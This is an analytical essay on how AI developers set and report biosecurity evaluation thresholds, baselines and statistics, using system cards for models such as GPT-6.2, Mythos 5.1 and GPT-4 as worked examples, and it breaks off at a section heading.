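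It could say so before testing the next model, for example by committing to treat CB-2 as crossed once most of its experts give a rating of 4, or once generalist teams match specialists in three exercises out of four. Critics would argue about the numbers, but everyone could see whether a result had met them.

### A trial that came close to its line

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it did have a numerical line for a trial with human participants. It had to judge whether the model crossed CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a predecessor of CB-2, and concluded that it did not. In a text-based expert uplift trial with no laboratory work, participants scored substantially higher with Opus 4.5 than with earlier models and made fewer critical errors, but the remaining errors still made their protocols unworkable.

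Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic seemed to be ruling out CBRN-4 mostly based on this one trial, even though the model had come extremely close to the threshold and it was unclear how far to trust the trial. Greenblatt thought the conclusion was very probably correct, but largely for reasons not in the system card, such as the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big leap from its predecessors, and thought someone relying only on the card should be much less sure. Greenblatt wanted outsiders to review the biology tests and give their own judgement.

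Anthropic had already conceded part of this, writing that the rule-out was "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like" and that a clear rule-out might soon be difficult or impossible. It attributed much of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of state weapons programmes, about which much is secret, and of how a model's abilities would translate into real-world risk.

One clear advantage of the numerical line was that Greenblatt could see that the model was close to it and could object. A reader of the four weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 cannot tell how close that model is to CB-2.

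A model that scores close to the line on a test is not necessarily close to the threshold. Anthropic calls tests of this kind "rule-out" evaluations and describes them as early proxies for the threshold. It sets their lines low on purpose, so that a model below the line is clearly below the threshold too. A model slightly above the line might still be far from the threshold. This reasoning fails if Anthropic set the line too high, and a company that isn't sure how abilities translate into risk can't be very sure that it set the line low enough.

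### Tests with no line

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for biology tests for the High threshold, tests for the Critical threshold and "additional informational assessments". This is useful because readers know which threshold a score bears on before they see the score.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) also describes three exploratory tests from OpenAI's system card that were new to Turner. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have looked up the answers. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately. The third test, from Sequitur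 Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. The model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance.

OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift in the laboratory simulation. It calls the other two tests exploratory, and the descriptions Turner quotes include no threshold for them either.

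This is better than making up a number, because nobody has much experience with models that run laboratories, and a threshold without reasoning behind it would look more authoritative than it was. Readers will still supply their own thresholds. A worried reader will notice that a model is doing weeks of laboratory work by itself, while a reassured one will notice that the laboratory is simulated and unusually well equipped. OpenAI's sentence at least makes clear to both that the company has not drawn either conclusion. But a company that sets its threshold after seeing the scores can put it just above its own model's score. OpenAI could avoid that suspicion by publishing a threshold before it tests its next model.

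OpenAI was more definite about its overall verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. It "determined" that the models meet the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had earlier decided to "treat" GPT-5 as High in biology, as it had with ChatGPT Agent.

The Critical threshold is less clear. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted slightly lower results on the tests for High and slight progress on the tests for Critical. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical label in biology but was "not so confident that they don't", and would have worried more if OpenAI had not already rated them Critical in cybersecurity. Two experts in pandemic science gave OpenAI some reassurance. They used minimal prompts to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards, and reported that it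 struggled to combine known concepts creatively. Anthropic's reviewers had found much the same weakness in Mythos 5.1.

An outside evaluator can add evidence without applying anyone's threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and lower on two other knowledge tests. This finding compares two models, but a headline writer could easily report it as showing that GPT-6.2 Astra is below Critical. That would not follow, because a small improvement can take a model across a threshold if its predecessor was just short of it.

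Comparing thresholds across companies is harder still. On Advanced Screening Evasion, SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%. On the different test that Anthropic used, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten. These scores don't show a sevenfold difference in ability, because the tests differ and Anthropic's count gives no credit for a design that meets four criteria out of five.

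### What happens when a threshold is reworded

Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4 and that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in 2026, so the two models were judged against different thresholds. On a timeline, the findings would look like the same result repeated after ten months of progress.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described a model as crossing CBRN-4 if it could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. CB-2 concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists on any well-resourced team. Suppose a model takes over so much routine work that a second-tier programme catches up with the leaders but still relies on its few top scientists. That model has crossed CBRN-4 but not CB-2. A model that can replace a programme's top scientists would cross only CB-2 if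 the programme lacked the facilities to use their designs. Because a model can cross either threshold without crossing the other, an old CBRN-4 verdict can't be converted into a new CB-2 one.

There is a good case for the new wording. Anthropic can hire specialists and see whether a model does their job, but it has no practical way of finding out what it would take for one secret state programme to match another. A suspicious reader will still notice that Anthropic said it was finding the old threshold hard to rule out, and was using a different one the next year. The change may have made the threshold more lenient, or stricter for some models, and the two definitions alone don't show which.

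Anthropic could have answered much of this suspicion by judging one model under both definitions. If Mythos 5.1 was below CBRN-4 as well as CB-2, the change in wording made no difference to the verdict, but if it was above CBRN-4, the change mattered a great deal. Anthropic gives a verdict on novel weapons only under the new definition in the Mythos 5.1 card.

The company is more careful with individual tests, and it published VCT scores from both versions of the software. On the RNA task, Anthropic found that two new measures separated recent models better than the original ones. The first is how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences, and the second is the median quality of its designs. Anthropic reports both but still applies its benchmarks to the original measures, so a reader can judge Mythos 5.1 by the same benchmarks as earlier models.

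## Choosing what to compare the result with

Anthropic's threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the average score of human experts, but other baselines are possible. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared several on the same test. Novices with only the internet scored 0.051, experts scored 0.222, and novices who could use a range of AI models from 2025 scored 0.277. OpenAI's o3, one of those models, had scored 0.438 by itself. Depending on the baseline, a journalist could correctly report that AI made novices more than five times as accurate, that it put them slightly ahead of experts, or that they did worse than a model whose answers they could have copied.

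| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| People with only the internet | Does the model add anything to what people can already look up? |
| People with an older model | Does the new model help people more than the tools they already have? |
| Novices | Is the task hard for someone without training? |
| Experts | Has the model, or a novice using it, reached the level of people who already have the skill? |
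| The company's previous model | Is the new model more capable than the last one? |
| Freely available models | Could someone get the same help without this model? |

The right comparison depends on the claim. CB-1 is about people with basic training, so the most relevant comparison is between novices with the model and novices without it. CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, so the comparison has to include them.

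A comparison with "only the internet" also needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues had their internet-only group avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results, so the group was using the internet roughly as it was before AI models. On one long virology task, the researchers also gave every participant the key published paper. Participants with only the internet scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, which the researchers regard as statistically similar. They suspect that the paper saved participants the search that a model would have helped with, although refusals and a missing part of the instructions also make the result harder to interpret.

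### Total risk and added risk

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. This looks alarming next to the experts' 0.221, but harmless next to Mythos 5's 0.59, because the new model is no better than one Anthropic had already released.

Comparing the result with experts helps assess total risk, which is all the danger that exists once the model is released. Comparing it with Mythos 5 helps assess added risk, the part of that danger caused by this release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call these absolute and marginal risk in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They consider added risk a sensible measure in general, and an easier one, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate total risk well.

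Small additions accumulate. Suppose that novices with only the internet succeed at some task 5% of the time, and that each new model raises this by three percentage points (the numbers are invented). In every system card, the developer can truthfully report that the model is only slightly more helpful than its predecessor. Yet after ten models, novices succeed 35% of the time. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. McCaslin and colleagues warn of the same "ratcheting" when companies compare models only with other models.

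Comparing a model with a competitor's could also lead a company to weaken its safeguards because the competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to added risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues argue that a second dangerous model can still add to the danger, because it may reach more users and because someone could combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone. The company would also have to judge the competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, when its own are already hard to assess.

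OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how to report total risk and added risk separately. Anyone can download these models and retrain them, so OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology. It asked whether this version reached the High threshold (total risk) and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what freely available models could do in biology (added risk). OpenAI answered no to both. A reader who rejects arguments based on added risk can still assess the answer about total risk.

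The second answer depended heavily on timing. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During testing, two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that these were advanced enough that releasing its own model would make little difference. A few weeks earlier, the same scores might have supported a different conclusion about added risk, but the conclusion about total risk would have been the same.

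Companies often don't make clear which baseline they are comparing a result with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that they specify whether it is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. Including a date, as in "compared with the tools available in 2023", would make the baseline hard to misread.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

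SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the VCT. Each question describes a problem with a virology experiment, often with an image. The writers wanted practical questions whose answers people couldn't find online. Many of the questions require tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down.

Experts answered questions in their own sub-areas of virology. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged only 22.1%.

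The scoring explains much of this. Each question lists statements, usually four to ten, and a correct answer has to include every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 23% of the time (0.78⁶). The questions are also so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, as Ho and Berg point out.

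By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 58% gets each statement right about 91% of the time. A lead of 2.6 to 1 on whole questions could therefore come from a lead of 91% to 78% on single statements. These figures are rough, because real errors are not independent and the lists vary in length. The larger lead still matters, because one bad judgement can ruin an experiment.

The score of 58% shows that Mythos 5.1 is much better than a typical virologist at diagnosing written laboratory problems under these conditions. It doesn't show that the model would beat a virologist who had a week and could ask colleagues. It also doesn't show how much a novice would gain from the model, since the novices in the trial fell well short of what o3 could do alone.

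Beating the experts on this test is also no longer new. According to Cai, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the median virologist, and by the spring of 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of them. In its card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the test saturated because models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Later scores have proved them right, showing that a test can still separate strong models long after they pass the experts.

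Readers need to check which human score belongs to which test. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI reports a human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Someone who mistakenly compared Mythos 5.1's score with that average would see a lead of 18 points instead of 36.

### Expert-level scores without an agreed meaning

The VCT is one of many biology tests on which models have overtaken people. In a June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most of the public question sets. By the time of the review, they scored clearly above the experts, and close to the maximum on most sets.

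Nobody had established what this meant for weapons. In ProtocolQA, for example, the model has to find errors that the test's writers added to published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Many questions in another test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. They considered the VCT substantially more informative than either, but were still reluctant to infer from it that models help amateurs.

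They concluded that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous. So they thought Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

### How good the human baseline is

Readers need to know the conditions under which experts worked to interpret an expert score, but researchers often leave these out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These tests measured general ability, but the same omissions would make a biology score just as hard to interpret.

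McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited and motivated them, how long they had, and what tools they could use. They also ask about any differences between the human test and the model's. Tired or badly paid experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In McCaslin and colleagues' fictional example report, 15 experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores.

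The expert baseline also depends on which statistic is used. OpenAI gave its version of ProtocolQA to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. A company could honestly call either figure the expert baseline, but a model that scored 48% would be above the first and below the second.

Zhang and colleagues' finding that novices with models beat experts on the VCT needs similar care. The group that answered the written questions had only ten people. Some participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, which probably made them better at using the models than most novices. The researchers describe the participants' time as ample, whereas the experts had at most half an hour per question. The finding is still striking because the internet-only novices did so badly, but part of the lead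 over the experts may come from the extra time.

When the models being compared have different tools, the mismatch can strengthen or weaken the conclusion. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, its own models could browse the web, while the Chinese models could not and had no special training in biology. This probably made the Chinese models look weaker than they were, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that its release added little. If OpenAI had been arguing that its model was far ahead, the same mismatch would have weakened the argument.

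### Two comparisons in the Mythos 5.1 card

The human baseline for the RNA design task is unusually good. Dyno Therapeutics graded its 57 participants by the same rubric as the model. They had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of computing time. But Dyno has been collecting these results since 2018, and the software available to participants has improved a great deal since. Scores by year would show whether the baseline has been rising.

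Anthropic also ran a version of the task to test whether models learn from earlier attempts. Each model received eight graded reports by an older model, 24 hours of computing time and twice the usual text allowance. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in this version. No human had the same advantages, and Anthropic states that its results from this version are not comparable with the human scores. The results show that the model can build on previous work, but not whether it does so better than a person. To find out, Dyno could give some of its participants the same eight reports and an extra day.

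The crop-disease exercise has a different gap: all five teams used the model, so comparing them can't show how much the model adds. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease, so the comparison can show how much a specialist adds to a team that already has the model.

Suppose that the specialists scored 70 and the generalists 66 with the model's help (invented numbers). If they would have scored 65 and 30 without it, the model made up for nearly all of the generalists' missing expertise. If they would have scored 66 and 62, the model helped everyone slightly and the task never needed a specialist. The exercise would have produced the same scores in both cases.

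Seven of the nine participants judged the task impossible without the model, which counts against the second explanation. Biologists with doctorates have some idea of what they can do in 16 hours, so their opinion is worth reporting. But none of them tried the task without the model, and people can be wrong about how a model helps them. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial most often rated explanations and finding information as the most useful help, while the researchers' analysis suggested that correcting errors mattered more. Testing a few generalist teams without the model would have given better evidence than the survey.

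### Ratios and gaps

Even with a good baseline, a company can describe the same difference as a ratio or in percentage points. A model that raises the success rate from 2% to 4% doubles it but adds only two percentage points. A model that raises it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds twenty points. In a thousand attempts, the first increase means 20 more successes and the second means 200 more.

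Three tests from Zhang and colleagues' trial show how much the choice of comparison matters. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is a question set like the VCT, and the DNA fragment task involves writing code.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 23 points |
| DNA fragment task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 61 points |
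| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 31 points |

By ratio, the models helped most on the VCT. By gap, they helped least there.

The trial's headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but the researchers also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The larger number is probably an odds ratio, because the uncertainty range printed with it is for an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer rose from 5:95 to about 17:83, a factor of 3.9, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. When a success rate rises, the odds always rise by a larger factor, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the ratio of success rates will overestimate the effect.

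Ratios also have a ceiling, which falls as the baseline rises. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of five times an internet-only baseline of 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic had not explained whether scores could exceed 100%. If they can't, no model could have reached the threshold. If people succeed 60% of the time without the model, even a perfect model can multiply their success rate by only about 1.7.

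The gap between two rates can also mislead. If the success rate on each step of a task rises from 90% to 99%, the gap is only nine points, but the chance of completing ten independent steps rises from 35% to 90%. The importance of a change also depends on how common the harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. A reader who has both original rates can work out whichever figure is relevant.

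### The comparisons a report should always print

For each important test, a company should print the actual scores for four comparisons.

- A fixed human baseline, such as experts or people without AI, shows how far models have come in total.
- The company's previous model shows what has changed since the last release.
- The strongest freely available model shows what people could do anyway.
- The people named in the threshold, with and without the model, show how much it helps those the company is worried about.

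Each human score should come with the number of people tested and their background, time limit, tools and pay. If a comparison is missing, the company should explain why. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline may be illegal, uninformative or too expensive, but they ask for the reason and for some other way to interpret the score.

For Mythos 5.1 on the VCT, Anthropic gave the expert average and the score of Mythos 5. It could also have given the score of the best downloadable model and said that it had not compared novices with and without Mythos 5.1. A new trial for every release may be impractical, since some participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial worked for two months. Anthropic could still cite the 0.051 and 0.277 from that trial if it made clear that the novices used models from 2025.

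## Reporting the size of an effect and its uncertainty

Even a well-chosen comparison doesn't establish whether the difference is due to chance or how large the true effect might be. OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial of January 2024 shows how much the answers depend on how a company reports its statistics. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4, so the trial is of little use for judging today's risk, but much the same dispute would arise with a current model.

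### What OpenAI did

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half the biologists and half the students to use the internet alone, and the rest to use the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

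| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the students had the ordinary one, so the two columns are not a fair comparison of experts with students. OpenAI suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from GPT-4's long answers, since people searching the internet don't write down everything they find. OpenAI saw no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

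### The dispute over the correction

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That rule works badly when they run many tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference, and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 92% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

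The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. None of the differences OpenAI reported was significant after the correction. In a footnote, the company wrote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had made no correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". The sentence above the footnote gives separate differences for experts and students, so it is unclear which one OpenAI meant.

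Marcus thought the footnote gave the real result. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that people with a language model would be more accurate, so it needed only one test. Marcus concluded that OpenAI had, probably by accident, made a real effect look like noise.

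The case for correcting for multiple outcomes is that almost any outcome can look like the obvious one afterwards. If completeness had passed the test and accuracy had not, a critic could have argued that completeness mattered more, because missing details are what stop a novice. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance*, a guide to judging medical trials, warns that the risk of a false finding can grow with the number of outcomes. It recommends that researchers name a primary outcome before the trial starts and base their conclusion on it.

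If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main question in advance, it could have tested accuracy at the 5% level and corrected the other comparisons, which would have settled most of this argument. Marcus is right that accuracy was the natural main question and that the correction was severe, especially since the same people did all five tasks and their scores were probably related. But because OpenAI didn't do this, readers have to trust that accuracy would have been the main question whatever the results were. Marcus also wanted the follow-up to be a single preregistered test.

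The table shows what the correction changes for the experts' accuracy. It assumes that their average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an invented figure, and uses two-sided tests, which look for harm as well as help. (OpenAI used one-sided tests, which detect help slightly more easily.)

| | No correction | Correction for 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Range of plausible gains | 0.03 to 1.73 | −0.61 to 2.37 |
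| Verdict | Significant | Not significant |
| Chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points | About 80% | About 27% |

The best estimate is the same in both columns. The correction makes OpenAI less likely to report a nonexistent effect but much more likely to miss a real one. A journalist who reads only the verdict would think the two columns describe different experiments. OpenAI could have avoided this misreading by printing both the corrected and uncorrected results, along with the number of tests it had corrected for.

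### One interval, two headlines

The ranges in the table are confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Over many trials, the method for calculating it produces intervals that contain the true effect 95% of the time. This does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, because that probability also depends on what was plausible before the trial. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a review of 55 studies, found such misunderstandings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

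The students' gain of 0.25 points has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.1, assuming the same standard deviation. Suppose biosecurity specialists had agreed that a gain of 0.75 points would be worrying (also an invented figure). One journalist sees that the interval includes zero and writes, "GPT-4 gives students no significant help". Another sees that it includes 0.75 and writes, "GPT-4 could give students a dangerous boost".

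Neither headline is false, but both leave out half of the interval. The trial was too imprecise to tell a harmless model from a worrying one. OpenAI could have made this clear to people who have never heard of a confidence interval by writing that a gain of half a point fitted the students' results just as well as no gain at all. (The estimate of 0.25 lies halfway between the two.)

### What a trial of this size could miss

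*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls it one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature to read a non-significant result as "no effect". A trial that is too small, or whose scores vary too much, can miss a real difference.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if there is one. Researchers measure the effect in standard deviations so that they can compare trials that use different scales. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a reference table, gives the number of people a trial needs for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column below is calculated for groups the size of OpenAI's.

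| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Power with 25 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 26 | 79% |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64 | 41% |
| 0.2 (small) | 393 | 11% |

A trial with 25 people per group therefore has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, and it would miss a medium effect more often than not. With the correction for 50 tests, the effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have the same chance of detection. OpenAI warned that it could detect only "very large" effects, which gives readers little idea of what it could have missed. If the standard deviation was 1.5 points, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is 1.2 points, and it would have been clearer to write "We could easily have missed a true gain of less than 1.2 points."

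The scoring may have made effects harder to detect. As Walsh pointed out, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones. This makes sense because a mistake at the start can ruin everything after it, but it also means that two people who know almost the same amount can get very different scores. The wider variation in scores lowers statistical power.

### Which mistake the statistics should prevent

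The usual settings accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that this treats a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. That may suit a psychology experiment, where a false finding can mislead other researchers for years, but it is an odd choice for a safety test.

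OpenAI applied a strict test of statistical significance and reported that no result passed. It warned against relying on significance alone, because many statistical methods aim to minimise false alarms and, in its view, missing a danger could be the worse mistake. It still thought the results indicated that GPT-4 "may increase" experts' ability to find dangerous information.

Researchers have since proposed opposite remedies. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that trials of harmful uplift have at least 95% power, use lenient corrections, and report both corrected and uncorrected results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.5% rather than 5%, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents.

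The two proposals would cost a company about the same. To detect a medium effect with the usual 80% power, a trial needs about 105 people per group under the first and about 110 under the second, compared with 64 under the ordinary settings. The proposals differ most when a company has already run a small trial and must decide how to describe the result. For a safety decision, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, because a false alarm usually leads to more testing or unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect could mean that no further testing is done and no safeguards are added. Under both proposals, companies would also report the effect size with its confidence interval, so readers can apply whichever standard they prefer.

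Some researchers would rather use laboratory studies to describe how people and AI systems work together than to test a hypothesis. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), there is no objectively best sample size for such descriptive studies, although larger is generally better. Descriptive studies are a sensible way to find out where a model helps and where people get stuck, but a company that wants to claim that its model gives no dangerous help still needs to show how large an effect it has ruled out.

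### A rule that rewards small trials

The argument over corrections is still relevant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The 527 non-expert participants planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with about 45 people in most groups. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some made a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day.

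Before the trial, the researchers defined "material uplift" as a gain that was significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people made a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

Fixing a minimum size in advance is better than asking only whether an effect differs from zero, since a very large trial can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. But the rule sets a strict standard for declaring danger and doesn't cover how to establish safety. On OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10, a minimum of a tenth of the range is 0.9 points, so the experts' 0.88 would have fallen just short, even without the correction. In the example above, the interval around 0.88 extended to 1.73, nearly twice the minimum.

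A rule like this also gives a company a reason to run small trials. With fewer participants, a real effect is less likely to reach significance, and the company is more likely to report no material uplift. The problem is greatest when a company retests a model after adding safeguards. Amazon retested a model this way and reported that it no longer exceeded the company's thresholds. A second trial with far fewer people could produce the same result even if the safeguards did nothing, so readers need the size of each trial and its intervals.

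### Showing that a harmful effect is absent

A company can remove this incentive by reversing the test. It assumes that the model is harmful and drops that assumption only if the data rule out a harmful effect. Before the trial, it sets a margin, the smallest gain that would worry it. After the trial, it checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. If so, it can report that any gain is probably too small to matter by the company's own definition. No trial can show that the gain is exactly zero.

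*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the method for psychologists, and drug regulators have long used a version of it to decide whether two medicines are interchangeable. Regulators usually test for differences in both directions, but a safety tester needs only the upper limit, because the concern is how much a model could help attackers. The conventional 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at the upper end.

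For the students in the GPT-4 trial, the 90% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.96, still assuming a standard deviation of 1.5. With a margin of 0.75 points, the model fails because the interval extends above the margin. The gain is not significantly above zero, but it is also not shown to be below the margin. Lakens calls this outcome "undetermined". A smaller trial would no longer help the company, because the interval would be wider and even less likely to fit below the margin.

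The company has to fix the margin, like any threshold, before it sees the data. Otherwise, it could see an upper limit of 0.96 and then choose a margin of one point so that the result falls within it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of choosing a round number.

Setting a margin is difficult in biology because nobody has established how many extra points on a written test would make an attack more likely. OpenAI acknowledged this about its own trial. When researchers have no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their study has enough power to detect. That may be reasonable in psychology, but in safety testing it would let a company with a small trial choose a wide margin. It would be safer to have biosecurity specialists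 set a margin and publish their reasons, even if the margin is imperfect.

The number of participants a company needs depends on the margin and on how much the model really helps. The numbers below give the company an 80% chance of passing the test. Those for a model with no effect come from the one-sided column of the MRC CBU table, and the others are calculated the same way.

| Margin, in standard deviations | People per group if the model has no effect | People per group if the true effect is a third of the margin |
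|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 | About 45 |
| 0.5 | 51 | About 110 |
| 0.2 | 310 | About 700 |

In the example, a margin of 0.5 standard deviations is 0.75 points. If GPT-4 truly raised the students' scores by 0.25 points, OpenAI would have needed about 220 students, not the 50 it had, to have a good chance of showing that the gain was below the margin. Ruling out even a small effect would take at least 620 people for a single kind of participant. Amazon's trial had 527 people for all four types of weapon, after inviting over 7,000.

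Money is not the only reason to keep trials small. OpenAI limited the size of its trial partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats, and it expected other companies to run trials too. Companies could use fewer participants by having each one work both with and without the model, as one of Amazon's groups did, although practice on the first attempt can then affect the second. They could also agree on the same tasks and combine their results. Until they do, most companies will be unable to rule out small effects, and they should state this in their reports.

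A margin on the average can also miss a few people who benefit greatly. On one of OpenAI's tasks, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fits Marcus's worry about a single malicious expert, but the evidence is weak. If the same five people would have reached that score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. The worry is still reasonable, and a company that shares it should set a margin for the number of people who reach a dangerous score as well as for the average.

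### Model runs and expert panels

Scores from tests without human participants are uncertain too, as Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model answers 58 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 48% to 68%, because another set of equally hard questions could have suited it better or worse. Repeating the same questions reduces the uncertainty from variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A report should therefore give the number of questions and the number of runs separately, and say whether the score is the average of the runs or the best of them.

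Expert panels are often so small that a median hides most of the useful information. For example, seven of nine biologists judged Anthropic's crop-disease task impossible without the model. If the nine were a random sample of similar biologists, the share of all such biologists who would agree with the seven could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. Collecting more ratings from the same few people doesn't help much, because the ratings still reflect only those people's opinions.

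Disagreement between experts is itself informative. In the Amazon trial, each plan's score used at least four ratings, and Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert when two ratings differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale. For a panel of three or four people, it is simplest to print every rating. A median would have hidden the 0 that one of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1.

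## Showing how hard the testers tried

A confidence interval allows for luck in which people took part or which questions came up, but not for the possibility that someone else could get much more out of the same model. If testers set a tight time limit or leave out a useful tool, a model might score 40%, with a narrow interval, on tasks that it could otherwise do 80% of the time.

### Lower and upper limits

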